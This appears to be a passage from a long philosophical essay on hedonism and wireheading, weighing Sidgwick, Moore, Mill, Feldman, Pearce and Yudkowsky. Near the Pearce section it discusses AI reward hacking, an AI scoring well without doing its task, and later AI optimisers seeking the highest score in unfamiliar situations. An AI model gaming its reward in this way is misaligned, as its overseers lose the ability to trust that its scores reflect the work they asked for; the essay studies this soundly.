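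Suppose first that non-naturalists are right and goodness is something over and above the natural world. Introspection then acquaints us with the feeling of pleasure but not with the extra property of goodness. Carlsmith says that if that property belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure, we would have the same feelings and the same beliefs about what is good. A hedonist could add that we have a faculty of intuition that detects goodness, but her opponents could appeal to the same faculty. Carlsmith imagines a physicist, Phoebe, who has signed a statement refusing to enter an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, a hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one for her own good. Wendell, another neighbour, strongly intuits that this is wrong. If Wendell can intuit that the pleasure of his bath is good, he might also be able to intuit that Allan has wronged Phoebe.

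Sinhababu is a naturalist who thinks that goodness is pleasure in the way that water is H2O. On his view, people who are acquainted with pleasure are also acquainted with goodness, but they can't learn from this that the two are the same, just as they can't learn from swimming that water is H2O. Carlsmith makes this objection to the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, who thinks that our concept of goodness comes from the feeling of pleasure, so that "good" means feeling that way. If she is right about the concept, hedonism follows, but a person can't check a theory about concepts by paying attention to a pleasant experience.

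Sinhababu has a separate argument that goodness is pleasure. He says that a good thing is one that should please every possible being with moral feelings, and that a feeling is as it should be when it is accurate. He takes accuracy to be sameness, as when a picture looks the same as its subject. Pleasure is therefore accurate for every possible being when its object is also pleasure, so pleasure is what should please everyone. The weak point is the claim that accuracy is sameness. A thermometer can measure a fever accurately without having one, and a mother's delight at her son's recovery seems accurate if he has recovered, whether or not he is enjoying himself.

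Even if introspection did show that pleasure is good, this could mean only that there is nothing wrong with pleasure as such and that people usually welcome it, which nearly everyone accepts. To justify choosing a hundred stimulated minds over ten ordinary lives, the planner also needs to know that more pleasure is always better, that nothing else is good in itself, and that the pleasures of separate minds add up. Sinhababu offers part of this by claiming it is a conceptual truth that, other things equal, a state of affairs is better the more goodness it contains. But people can't learn how to add up the goodness in different minds by examining their own.

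If these replies succeed, hedonists can no longer claim to have a kind of evidence that nobody else has. Hedonism could still be true, and Carlsmith grants that our conviction that pleasure is good is unusually strong. But if Sinhababu's first argument is sound and introspection is no exception to it, we should give up the belief that pleasure is good along with our other moral beliefs.

### Can anything benefit us without our feeling it?

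Bramble's case for hedonism rests on the experience requirement, the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what her experiences are like. If this is true, a happy wirehead is no worse off just because her happiness corresponds to nothing in the world.

People disagree about whether the principle is obvious, so Bramble argues for it. If fame or success could benefit people without affecting their experience, he says, it could also benefit them after they are dead. But nothing can benefit the dead. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson became enormously famous after they died, and we don't conclude that their lonely, neglected lives were fortunate after all. He concludes that nothing can benefit people without affecting their experience.

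One might accept the requirement and still say that a person is better off if she both enjoys fame and really has it. Bramble replies that she could lose the fame without finding out. On this view, she would be worse off even though her experience stayed the same, which the requirement rules out.

The argument works better against fame than against knowledge or friendship. Van Gogh can be famous now, but he can't know anything, because only a living mind can. Someone can therefore think that knowledge is good for people whether or not it affects how they feel, and still agree that nothing benefits the dead. Bramble has then shown at most that things that can outlast a person, like fame, are not good for that person in themselves.

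James Fanciullo's *Reviving Hedonism* (2020) discusses a counterexample to the experience requirement from the philosopher Eden Lin. Adam lives a good life in the real world. Bill has exactly the same experiences, but he spends his whole life in an experience machine that runs by itself, and after his birth nobody knows he exists. Lin expects many people to judge that Adam is better off, but the experience requirement implies that he isn't.

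Fanciullo agrees that many people will judge this way, but thinks their judgement comes from a rule that does not apply to the case. He imagines a friend, Ann, who always lets you down. You need a lift to the hospital, and you are certain that this time she will take you. You would still be reluctant to say that you can count on her. In the same way, people have learned that being deceived usually ends in pain, so they still feel uneasy about Bill even though being deceived causes him no pain. Fanciullo builds on Matthew Silverstein's account, in which people come to want the truth for its own sake because wanting it has tended to lead to enjoyment.

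People could favour Adam for this reason whether hedonism is true or false. A father may have come to love his daughter because he enjoyed her company, but it does not follow that only his enjoyment matters.

Even if true, the experience requirement would not be enough to justify wireheading. Bramble assumes that the experiences that matter are pleasures and pains, but someone could accept the requirement and think that awe or understanding is valuable for reasons other than its pleasantness. Bramble also believes that a pleasure that merely repeats an earlier one adds nothing to how well a life goes as a whole, so on his view a century of unvarying bliss is worth no more than a short stretch of it. And the requirement concerns only what is good for a person, so it leaves open whether a world with a Vermeer in it is better than one without.

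### What knowledge is worth without feeling

Sidgwick tested the value of knowledge by taking away what normally comes with it. When a woman understands a proof, she is in a certain mental state, she probably feels some satisfaction, and what she believes is true, which is a relation between her mind and the world. Sidgwick thought the mental state by itself is neither desirable nor undesirable. Any value her knowledge has must therefore come from the satisfaction or from the relation.

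He admitted that people sometimes care about the relation. A man may prefer a painful truth to a comfortable fiction. If he later discovers that the supposed truth was false, he will think he chose wrongly, which would make no sense if he had only been choosing between two feelings. A man may also prefer being poor and free to living in luxury as a slave, even if he expects to enjoy freedom less.

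Sidgwick then asked whether such relations are worth having apart from the feelings that accompany or result from them. He thought that on calm reflection they are not, and that only the happiness they bring to sentient beings justifies the importance we give them. He held the same view of beauty. In a passage that G. E. Moore quotes in *Principia Ethica* (1903), Sidgwick says that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no one could contemplate.

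Sidgwick supported this with a second argument, about what people ordinarily praise. They seem to praise knowledge roughly in proportion to how much happiness it produces, and they complain of wasted effort when a line of research looks useless. In the dispute over experiments on live animals in his day, both sides generally argued about the benefits and the suffering. Sidgwick thought we would agree that even the pursuit of virtue goes too far when it is so fanatical that it makes people less happy.

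Moore answered that the second argument shows only that pleasure is a good guide to what is valuable. Perhaps the things that produce the most pleasure also tend to produce the most of whatever else is worth having.

Moore objected to the first argument that Sidgwick had considered what was left without the pleasure, but never the pleasure alone. Suppose that contemplating a painting without enjoyment has a value of 0, the bare enjoyment has a value of 2, and enjoying the painting has a value of 10. Sidgwick would be right that contemplation alone is worthless, but wrong to infer that all 10 units come from the enjoyment. Moore called such wholes organic because their value need not equal the sum of the values of their parts.

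Moore thought that if we imagine a mind conscious only of pleasure, we will not find it very good, however great the pleasure. He also said that Sidgwick would have to accept a heaven with no beauty or affection, only "a perpetual indulgence in bestiality", if it contained the most pleasure. A hedonist can reply that Moore has chosen a disgusting example, and that pleasure alone is so hard to imagine that our reaction to it is weak evidence of its value.

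If Moore is right, Sidgwick's test may still show that nothing is good unless someone enjoys it. That would mean a universe of libraries no one enjoys has no value, but it would give no reason to prefer bare enjoyment to enjoyed knowledge. Even so, Moore's view might lead the planner to choose wireheading. If each stimulated mind is worth 2 and each ordinary life 10, a hundred stimulated minds are worth 200 in total and ten ordinary lives only 100. To avoid that result, Moore must hold that bare pleasure is worth almost nothing or that small amounts of value cannot be added up in this way.

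### A common measure

Sidgwick ends by challenging anyone who still thinks happiness is only one good among several. We have to decide whether to pursue truth or beauty when we can't have both, and how far to pursue either when it will cause pain. To make these decisions we need a common standard for comparing goods, and it must cover happiness too unless we are prepared to say happiness is worthless. Sidgwick wrote that he had been unable to find or construct one that deserved serious consideration.

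The planner's choice shows how demanding this is. A hedonist only has to compare 1,000 units of pleasure with 80. Someone who also values friendship and knowledge has to say how much they are worth. For the ten ordinary lives to have more total value, each would need other goods worth more than 92 units of pleasure, on top of its 8 units of pleasure. Few people who would choose the ordinary lives could explain why those goods are worth 93 units per life rather than 50.

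Hedonists also say that their theory is simpler because it posits fewer things. *All My Writings On Utilitarianism*, a collection of blog posts, objects that opponents have to posit many features that make things good, "with no common tether". Sinhababu appeals to simplicity when he identifies goodness with pleasure. He argues that if pleasure is the only good we can reliably detect, it is simpler to suppose that goodness and pleasure are one thing than two things that always go together.

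But simplicity does not favour pleasure over any other single value. The theory that only knowledge is good is just as simple and also offers one standard for every choice. Hedonists therefore need another argument to show that pleasure is the right thing to measure, such as those from introspection, experience or isolation. The trade-offs between several values may also be hard to justify rather than undefined. Anyone can define them by choosing numerical weights, and people already weigh unlike things when they choose between a better-paid job and living near their parents.

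It is also unclear whether hedonists have a common measure. They need an exchange rate between pleasure and pain, and some of their critics reject the usual one. Classical utilitarians say that a tiny pleasure cancels out a tiny pain of the same intensity. The Center for Reducing Suffering's counterexample, "Torture for Micro Pleasures", is that enough tiny pleasures could then make up for someone's torture.

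They also need different pleasures to be comparable. Feldman points out that the warm, drowsy pleasure of lying on a beach feels nothing like the pleasure of a cold beer. Sinhababu thinks that both feel good in the same way, just as a lemon and a sunny sky both look bright. He concedes that if pleasures feel good in fundamentally different ways, there are several kinds of goodness. Hedonists would then face Sidgwick's question about how to compare them.

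Bramble's defence is that people are poor judges of their own experience, so they may fail to notice what all pleasures have in common. He borrows the example of a whining refrigerator that spoils someone's mood without her realising it until the noise stops. But the more often people miss such things, the less they can rely on introspection to tell them what is good. Sinhababu replies that even Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading sceptic about introspection, agrees that we can tell when we are in serious pain. This may show that introspection is sometimes reliable, but a common measure also requires people to judge how much pleasure different experiences give them. A woman who knows when she is in agony may have no idea whether an hour in the sun gives her twice as much pleasure as a cold beer.

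## Hedonists who try to avoid it

Some people who think value lies in pleasure, or in experience generally, do not want to endorse wireheading. They argue that a wirehead misses the best pleasures, or that pleasure is not the only thing that makes an experience good. They have to address both the man in Niven's story, whose pleasure has no content, and the woman in the experience machine, who has the experience of writing a great novel. A theory that implies one of these lives is bad may also imply that the other is good.

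### Mill's higher pleasures

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. Critics had called hedonism a doctrine fit for pigs. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill replied that the critics were the ones insulting human beings, because they assumed that people can enjoy only what pigs enjoy. People also take pleasure in thought, imagination and moral feeling, and he thought these pleasures were better in kind.

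Mill would ask people who know two pleasures which is better. If almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable pleasure. If they would put up with more discontent to have it, and would not give it up for any amount of the other they could enjoy, its quality matters far more than its quantity. When they disagree, the majority decides. Mill adds that we have no better way to compare amounts of pleasure or pain, since only someone who has felt two pains can say which is sharper.

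Mill was sure that people who had experienced both higher and lower pleasures would prefer the higher ones. He argued that hardly anyone would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have, and that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied".

The quality of the pleasures could change the planner's decision. Suppose the ten ordinary people have only higher pleasures and the stimulated minds have only lower ones. The ordinary lives contain 80 units of pleasure and the stimulated minds 1,000, so the ordinary lives are the better choice if each unit of higher pleasure is worth more than 12.5 units of lower pleasure.

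Moore objected that Mill had given up hedonism, because if two pleasures are equally pleasant and one is better, something other than pleasantness must make it better. *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?* (van der Deijl, 2018) argues that Mill does not contradict himself, because he can say that only pleasures have value and that their value depends on their quality. But Mill still has to explain why one quality counts for more than another. The natural explanations, such as that Porky's pleasures lack human warmth and respect, appeal to things other than pleasure.

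Roger Crisp's example of the composer and the oyster makes the problem harder. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster with one faint, primitive pleasure, but the oyster can live for as many millions of years as the soul likes. Even if a unit of Haydn's pleasure is worth 10,000 units of the oyster's, a long enough oyster life is still better. Mill could say that higher pleasures are infinitely better, but if that is a difference in pleasantness, reading poetry must feel infinitely more pleasant than sex. He could also say that each further year of the oyster's pleasure is worth less than the last, so that the total never passes some limit. Van der Deijl replies that if only pleasure matters, the same pleasure should not lose value because the oyster has had it before.

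Mill's competent judges are also a weak safeguard against wireheading. Nobody has experienced the sustained, intense pleasure that a perfected wire would give, so nobody is competent to compare it with reading Plato. If someone tried the wire and wanted to stay on it, Mill could say that she had lost her capacity for higher pleasures, as he says of people who start out with noble enthusiasms and later sink into indolence. That may be true of some people who choose the wire, but if Mill disqualifies all of them, the remaining judges' preference is no evidence against wireheading.

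Even if everyone rejected the wire, their reasons might not be about pleasure. Mill says "a sense of dignity" is the best name for what makes people unwilling to sink to a lower existence. He counts dignity as part of their happiness, but a scholar might refuse to become a contented fool because she values knowledge for its own sake.

The man in Niven's story clearly fails Mill's test, because he uses none of his higher faculties. The woman in the tank may pass, because she has to invent her characters and choose her words, and she uses as much imagination as a novelist with real readers. If the quality of a pleasure is just how it feels, a more advanced wire could also give someone the feeling of understanding a proof without any proof. Mill describes happiness as mostly active, with many different pleasures and only moments of rapture. But he says this partly because intense pleasure does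 not last, and a wire might make it last.

### Feldman's adjustment for truth

Fred Feldman, who invented Porky, thinks the pleasure that matters is an attitude people take toward states of affairs, such as having won a race. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) sets out the simplest version of this theory. The value of someone's life is the total intensity of the pleasures she takes in things for their own sake, minus the total intensity of her pains of the same kind. An athlete can therefore have a good afternoon of painful training if she takes enough pleasure in it.

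This doesn't yet count against the experience machine, because the woman in the tank takes great pleasure in having written a novel. Feldman therefore offers a version of hedonism in which pleasure counts for more when its object is real. Berkovski (2012) states the rule as a formula in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*. A pleasure of intensity *i* adds *i* to the person's welfare if its object is real, and only *i* × *n* if it is not, where *n* is between 0 and 1 and substantially less than 1.

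Berkovski doesn't choose a value for *n*, but suppose it is 0.1. Adam lives in the real world, and Bill has the same experiences in a machine. Both take pleasure of intensity 10 in a friend's affection. Adam gains 10 units of welfare and Bill gains 1. But if the machine could raise the intensity of Bill's pleasure above 100, he would be better off than Adam under this rule.

Under this rule, how much a pleasure counts also depends on what the person is pleased about. Berkovski imagines a man who loves cheesecake and hates chicken, and who enjoys a chicken dessert that he believes is cheesecake. His pleasure counts for less if he is pleased to be eating cheesecake, but it counts in full if he is pleased to be experiencing that taste, because he really is experiencing it.

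A wirehead can pass in the same way. If the man in Niven's story takes pleasure in the fact that he is feeling this sensation, his pleasure keeps its full value, because he really is feeling it. The planner's hundred stimulated minds could also be pleased about their own sensations, and they would still have 1,000 units between them. Adjusting for truth therefore has the opposite weakness to Mill's test, since it counts against the woman with the imaginary novel but not against the man with the blank grin. It also doesn't count against a mathematician in the tank who takes pleasure in having found a valid proof, because the proof is valid there too.

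Feldman can exclude the man with the grin by also adjusting the value of a pleasure for how much its object deserves to please us. Pleasure then counts for more when its object is good or beautiful, and for less when its object is evil or ugly. If pleasure in a bare sensation counted for only a twentieth of its intensity, each stimulated mind would have 0.5 units of welfare. A hundred of them would have 50 units, fewer than the 80 in the ordinary lives if those lives kept their full value. But someone has to decide which objects deserve our pleasure, and Heathwood describes the resulting theory as a hybrid of hedonism and an objective list theory.

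It is doubtful whether either adjusted theory is still hedonism. Feldman's own criterion for hedonism, quoted in Heyns's master's thesis, is that all the basic bearers of intrinsic value must be "pure attributions of some sort of pleasure or pain". Feldman can argue that pleasure taken in a truth is a sort of pleasure. A reviewer of his book *Pleasure and the Good Life* grants that everything he values includes pleasure or pain, but thinks he has abandoned hedonism's guiding idea.

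Berkovski makes a similar objection. Adam is better off than Bill but doesn't have more pleasure, so the truth about his friend must contribute to his welfare. Feldman might reply that the friend's affection is part of Adam's pleasure, not an addition to it. Berkovski compares this to using the word "desk" for a desk together with the phone on it. Anyone can talk that way, but it doesn't show that the phone is part of the desk. Berkovski seems right that Feldman has added a second value, because on Feldman's theory a person without pleasure has no welfare, but when two people have the same pleasure, truth determines which of them is better off.

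### Raising the baseline of mood

David Pearce keeps hedonism's theory of value but proposes to change how people feel by raising the hedonic set-point, the level of mood to which people tend to return after good and bad events. In 1999 he called drugs and electrodes "dirty and inelegant stopgaps" and argued for genetic engineering instead. His 2026 revision of "Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering" keeps the proposal. He cites twin studies that attribute 40 to 60% of the variation in long-term well-being to genes. The brain also adapts to constant stimulation, for instance by reducing the number of receptors, so he thinks a lasting change has to alter the genes that control this adaptation.

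People's feelings would still respond to events. Suppose a woman's mood varies between −10 and 10, and engineering moves the range to between 20 and 40. A quarrel with a friend would still make her feel worse and give her a reason to make up, but her worst day would be better than her best day used to be. Pearce calls this life based on "information-sensitive gradients" of bliss.

Pearce points to people who are already unusually happy and still think clearly, work and care about others. One of them is Jo Cameron, whom he discusses in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview marking thirty years since his manifesto of that name. He also reports that when brain stimulation relieves severe depression, patients return to work and relationships instead of seeking more current. These cases suggest that people can be much happier without becoming passive. They are weaker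 evidence about moods far above anything a human has felt, and Pearce wants researchers to study people like Cameron for hidden drawbacks.

In the 2026 revision, Pearce also responds to critics who compare mood engineering to reward hacking in AI. They say that a person with an engineered mood would be like an AI that scores well without doing its task, because she would feel that her life was going well whether or not it was. Pearce replies that an AI's reward stands in for a goal its designers chose, but nobody designed humans to flourish and then chose pleasure as the measure. In his view, pleasure is the organism's own evaluation of its state, so raising the set-point changes that evaluation without cheating anyone.

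The reply only partly succeeds. An evaluation can be wrong even if nobody designed it. A man who feels secure in his marriage while his wife is preparing to leave him is mistaken about it. Pearce wants moods to carry information, which they can do only if they correspond to something besides themselves. He also agrees that flourishing includes achievement, relationships and knowledge, and says that his programme would leave these intact. This is a better answer to the critics, but a hedonist who gives it still has to say that these things matter only for the pleasure they bring.

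Pearce accepts that his programme could lead to wireheading in the bad sense if a genetic change increased liking but removed wanting. The resulting creature would enjoy itself passively and have no motive to do anything.

It is less clear whether the woman with the raised mood is also a wirehead. She gets at least 20 units of pleasure whatever happens, and only anything above that depends on events. Pearce can reply that genes already make some people cheerful regardless of events, and that these levels did not evolve to make anyone happy. If so, wireheading is a matter of degree. The degree matters, because a woman whose mood varied only between 39.9 and 40 might hardly notice a friend's death. Pearce writes that the dips "need not be deep", but the shallower they are, the closer her life comes to a wirehead's.

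### Why Pearce can stop before utilitronium

Classical utilitarians have a reason to reject even this future. If the woman's mood could stay at 40, every hour she spends at 30 is a loss, and converting her body into utilitronium would produce still more pleasure. For them, her dips in mood are worth keeping only while they help keep her and others happy.

Pearce avoids this result because he is a negative utilitarian, someone who gives priority to ending suffering. He thinks that once intelligent beings have abolished suffering, they have done everything morality requires. They may then create more pleasure, but they have no duty to destroy a happy civilisation to get it. He still favours great happiness, because he wants to eliminate even boredom, disappointment and the faint regret that life is not all one had hoped for.

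As Pearce states it, his view favours a universe of utilitronium over a painless civilisation. In the interview with Pearce and Joy, he accepts the label "lexical" negative utilitarian, which he explains as someone who uses happiness to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. Neither of these outcomes contains any suffering, so happiness decides between them, and utilitronium has more. To avoid this conclusion, Pearce has to drop the tie-breaker and hold that only suffering matters, as he says elsewhere in the same interview. But then an empty universe is as good as a blissful one. Pearce knows the objection that a negative utilitarian should painlessly destroy the world, and worries that it puts people off his programme. He says he is not plotting to do this, although he does think it would have been better if life full of suffering had never existed.

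Pearce also suggests a compromise. Our descendants could keep their varied, intelligent happiness and convert only the lifeless matter outside their civilisation into utilitronium. He expects most people would not mind if someone did this to a rock on the far side of the moon. A classical utilitarian would lose very little by agreeing, since the civilisation would take up only a tiny part of a universe otherwise filled with utilitronium, but she would still have to regard that part as a waste of matter.

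### Wireheading that keeps people motivated

In *Wireheading Done Right*, published on his blog Qualia Computing in 2016, Andrés Gómez Emilsson accepts the word "wirehead" and tries to design a better wirehead. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria is the excitement of exercise, stimulants or looking forward to something. Slow euphoria is the calm of a massage, a hug or an opioid. Spiritual euphoria comes from philosophy, meditation or psychedelic drugs, and concerns how someone sees the world as a whole.

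Emilsson thinks that ordinary attempts at wireheading fail because people pursue one kind of euphoria at a time. The brain responds less to each successive dose, then produces the opposite feeling when the dose wears off. Even if engineers removed both effects, constant fast euphoria would reinforce whatever a person was doing, so that she might repeat one task for tens of hours. Constant slow euphoria would make her less productive.

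Emilsson's solution is to rewire the brain so that each euphoria temporarily weakens itself and makes the next one easier to feel. His imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, wake up full of energy and work hard, spend the afternoon in creative and psychedelic states, and relax blissfully at night. They never feel bad, but they don't want to stay in any one state for long. He also wants wireheads to have an accurate picture of their surroundings and to produce information that other people find useful.

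His earlier research gives some support to the idea of changing how one feeling leads to another. He analysed the moods that hundreds of thousands of people had recorded on a social network, choosing from 176 words, and found that some, such as "hopeful" and "relieved", often came between depressed moods and happy ones. But this shows how people's moods ordinarily change, and nobody has built the cycle he describes. He expects building it to take billions of dollars of research.

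Emilsson's Leona and Link are wireheads who can work. But their pleasure follows a daily rhythm and would presumably continue even if a friend died. Emilsson keeps them alert and useful mainly because he fears that minds indifferent to how anyone feels would otherwise outcompete happy ones. If the happy minds were safe from competitors, or had machines to protect them, a hedonist would no longer need them to be alert or to work.

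### Valuing other kinds of experience

Like Bramble, van der Deijl accepts the experience requirement, but he denies that pleasure is the only good thing in experience. His view is a form of experiential pluralism. He suggests that novelty, beauty, compassion and a sense of understanding oneself also make experiences better.

Van der Deijl could have avoided the disagreement by using the word "pleasure" for every valuable experience, but he thinks this would hide real choices. He borrows an example from Aaron Smuts, who watched a scene in Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage* in which a husband tells his wife that he is leaving with another woman, and she begs to see the woman's picture. Smuts wanted to be having the experience but found nothing pleasant in it. Someone who watches Bergman instead of a cheerful comedy seems to give up some pleasure for something else, rather than swap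 one pleasure for another.

On van der Deijl's theory, the balance of pleasure over pain determines how well off a person is up to a certain level. Above that level, differences in well-being depend on the other goods, which matter more the better her life already is. These goods count only in experiences that include some pleasure. This explains why novelty doesn't help someone in agony, and why a new experience may do a person no good if she doesn't enjoy it at all. The theory fits the Bergman example less well, because it implies that the film added nothing to Smuts's well-being if he really felt no pleasure.

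Suppose the level is 50. Porky has 90 units of pleasure but no new experiences or human warmth, so his well-being stops at 50. A woman with 60 units of pleasure, close friends and a love of music might reach 75. The oyster also stops at 50, however long it lives. Van der Deijl can therefore prefer Haydn's life without claiming that Haydn's pleasures are infinitely better.

Setting a limit for each life does not settle the planner's choice, because she can create more lives. If pleasure alone can raise a life to 5 units of well-being, a hundred stimulated minds can have 500 units in total, and the ten ordinary people would need to average more than 50 each to exceed that. Van der Deijl's theory covers what makes a life good for the person living it, not how to add up well-being across lives. Someone who simply adds it up might therefore reject one oyster that lives for a million years but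 still choose a million oysters.

The woman in the tank does very well on this theory, because the machine can give her new and beautiful experiences, a feeling of closeness to other people, and a sense of understanding herself. Her friends do not exist, but van der Deijl agrees with the philosopher Antti Kauppinen that the truth of an experience cannot add to its value as an experience, because nobody experiences the truth itself. Van der Deijl admits that the experience machine is still an objection to his view, although he thinks recent criticism has weakened the objection. A planner who accepted the theory might have to build more elaborate minds than a hedonist would, but she could still keep them all in tanks.

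## The view that people value many things besides pleasure

The woman in the tank wanted to write a novel but has only had the experience of writing one. If only experience matters, this is not a loss. Another objection to wireheading is based on people's desires, many of which are for things outside their own minds.

### A pill for the joy of discovery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock in his essay *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, on the website Read the Sequences. Stock had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that actual science could not compete.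 Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one.

Scientists can take pleasure in discoveries without pleasure being what they are after, though Stock seems to have assumed that it must be. Yudkowsky gives the example of taking ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post. He is glad to have less pain, but that need not be his only reason for taking it, or even his main one. To reduce all of someone's values to happiness, one must show that happiness is the only consequence she cares about, not just that it plays a part in all her decisions or is the most important consequence of each.

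The pill lets us test this. Suppose a scientist expects 6 units of joy from a real discovery and 10 from the pill, but chooses the discovery. If she cares only about her own joy, she is making a mistake. If her choice is sound, she must value something about the discovery other than her joy at 4 units or more.

Yudkowsky thinks discoveries and works of art have value only if there is someone to enjoy them. He would not value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures nobody ever saw. He thinks full value requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it, which resembles Moore's view that a whole can be worth more than its parts. He would also refuse to enter a simulated world even if a second pill could make him forget that it was simulated, so he is not just trying to avoid the discomfort of knowing.

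A hedonist can accept all this as a description of what Yudkowsky wants and still think he might be better off with the pill, since people often want things that are bad for them. The exchange with Stock refutes the claim that everyone wants only pleasure, but ethical hedonism is a claim about what is good. To conclude that things besides pleasure are good, Yudkowsky also needs the premise that human values are the right standard for judging a future. He grants that evolution gave us these values and that other minds could lack them, but he thinks we have no other standard.

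### Why the list is hard to shorten

William Frankena's list of the many things that people value for their own sake includes pleasure, life, health, virtue, achievement, self-expression and a just distribution of goods and evils. Yudkowsky quotes the whole list in *Complexity of value*.

A hedonist may try to shorten the list by saying, for example, that people value freedom because it makes them happier. Yudkowsky suggests testing this by looking for a better way to produce the happiness. An agent that cared only about happiness might, if it had little power, give people a bit more freedom to make them a bit happier. If it had great power, it would set a large number of brains to maximum happiness and have no use for freedom. If we would still want freedom then, we do not want it only as a means. The hedonist's argument for wireheading uses the same facts, but she sees the wired brains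 as the best outcome, while Yudkowsky sees them as evidence that happiness was never our only aim.

He also imagines explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. It proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more, a human in a perfect simulation. When told that the person's relationships must be real, it asks what a good relationship is. Each explanation adds something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones, so a full description of what we want would be very long.

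Yudkowsky also argues more generally that no short principle could replace the long description, because most long strings of data have no short description. Fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990. But this is true of strings picked at random, and human values are not random. A few laws of physics describe an enormous number of facts, and Yudkowsky himself thinks that good reasoning about facts has a simple core. The example of freedom is better evidence that values are complex than this argument about compression.

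### Futures with one value missing

In 2009 Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that a future could lose almost all its worth if it lacked just one of the things people care about. In *Value is Fragile*, from Read the Sequences, he imagines minds that share nearly all human values and have the power to shape the future.

A mind without boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Yudkowsky does not expect intelligence to prevent this, because an efficient agent would explore for a while and then stick to the best option it found. People want novelty for its own sake, which he thinks is a peculiarity of how they evolved.

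A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy, but did not care whether they matched anything real, would become its own experience machine. It would feel that it had made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, without having done any of these things.

A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not sure this is possible, but he thinks a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be".

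Hedonists agree with Yudkowsky about the unconscious discoverers, since a universe without experience has no pleasure in it. They disagree about the other two futures, which could both be extremely pleasant. Utilitronium would have the faults of both, because it would repeat the same experience everywhere and that experience would be about nothing. Yudkowsky's examples make it plausible that such a future lacks something important, but his claim that value is fragile requires the stronger judgement that it is worth almost nothing.

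### Large deletions and small errors

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) objects that Yudkowsky's examples all reduce some part of human value to zero, so they are little evidence of what happens when a mind gets every part slightly wrong. A face without a nose does not look normal, but systems that learn from many photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Grace thinks forgetting boredom is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing down human values from memory. A system that learned from examples might instead value satisfaction a little more, relative to joy, than we do, and she finds it hard to see why that would be a disaster.

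Carlsmith agrees that the deletions are a special case, and adds that some of his friends endorse futures Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as endless repetition of the best experience, or experience machines. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, and these friends would keep their views on reflection, he has to regard their ideal future as hardly better than a universe of paperclips, his usual example of a worthless outcome. Similarly, two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each consider the other's utilitronium nearly worthless.

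The main reply is that even a slightly wrong goal becomes dangerous when a mind pursues it hard enough. In ordinary life, pleasure and friendship tend to go together, so a person who aimed only at pleasure would usually end up with some friends. A mind with the same goal that could choose from all possible arrangements of matter would pick the one with the most pleasure, which probably contains no friendship. Carlsmith describes this argument but does not consider it airtight, because its defenders have to explain when and why the two measures diverge.

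Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that some small errors are harmless. If an AI's measure of value is never off by more than 1 point, the outcome it chooses will be at most 2 points worse than the best one. They worry about a measure that is accurate in situations people understand but badly wrong elsewhere, because an AI seeking the highest score might find it in those unfamiliar situations.

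Forethought, a research organisation, offers a newer argument for fragility. It suggests that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six of them. The average is 0.78, but the single low score reduces the product to 0.021.

That result depends on the score of 0.03, which is close to a deletion, so it does not answer Grace. If all six scores were 0.95, the product would be about 0.74, and with thirty such scores it would be about 0.21. Small errors could therefore destroy most of the value, but only if there are many separate factors and they multiply. If the factors add up instead, thirty scores of 0.95 leave 95% of the value.

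Grace's objection does more to calm fears about AI than to help hedonism. A planner who counts only pleasure gives friendship and knowledge zero importance, as in Yudkowsky's examples, rather than getting their importance slightly wrong. Carlsmith's friends are a harder problem for Yudkowsky, because they know what the planner leaves out and do not mind.

### Learning values from human text

Yudkowsky's early examples assumed that somebody would have to write human values down. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that language models learn a great deal about human values from text people have written. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, usually gave sensible answers when people asked it whether an outcome was good or bad. Barnett concludes that it is easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested to specify human values about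 as well as an ordinary person can.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected an advanced AI to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting an AI to want those things. Barnett agrees that this is a separate problem and does not claim that GPT-4 solves it. Models also seem to organise values differently from people. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that some language models confuse moral value with grammatical and economic value.

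Human values are still hard to write down, but this is no longer a good reason to think that a machine cannot learn them. Learning them does not settle the dispute with hedonists, because human writing includes the opinions of both people who would take Stock's pill and people who would refuse it.

### Well-being as getting what one wants

Yudkowsky writes about what would make the future worth having. Desire theories of well-being apply a similar idea to a single life. The woman in the tank wants real readers and real friends, and seeming to have them does not fulfil those desires, so she is badly off in those respects even though she will never find out.

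Desire theories can also explain why a scientist should refuse Stock's pill. Suppose her desire to make a discovery has a strength of 70 and her desire to feel good 30. In the laboratory she makes the discovery but is too tired to enjoy it, so she gets 70 units of well-being. With the pill she feels wonderful and discovers nothing, so she gets 30.

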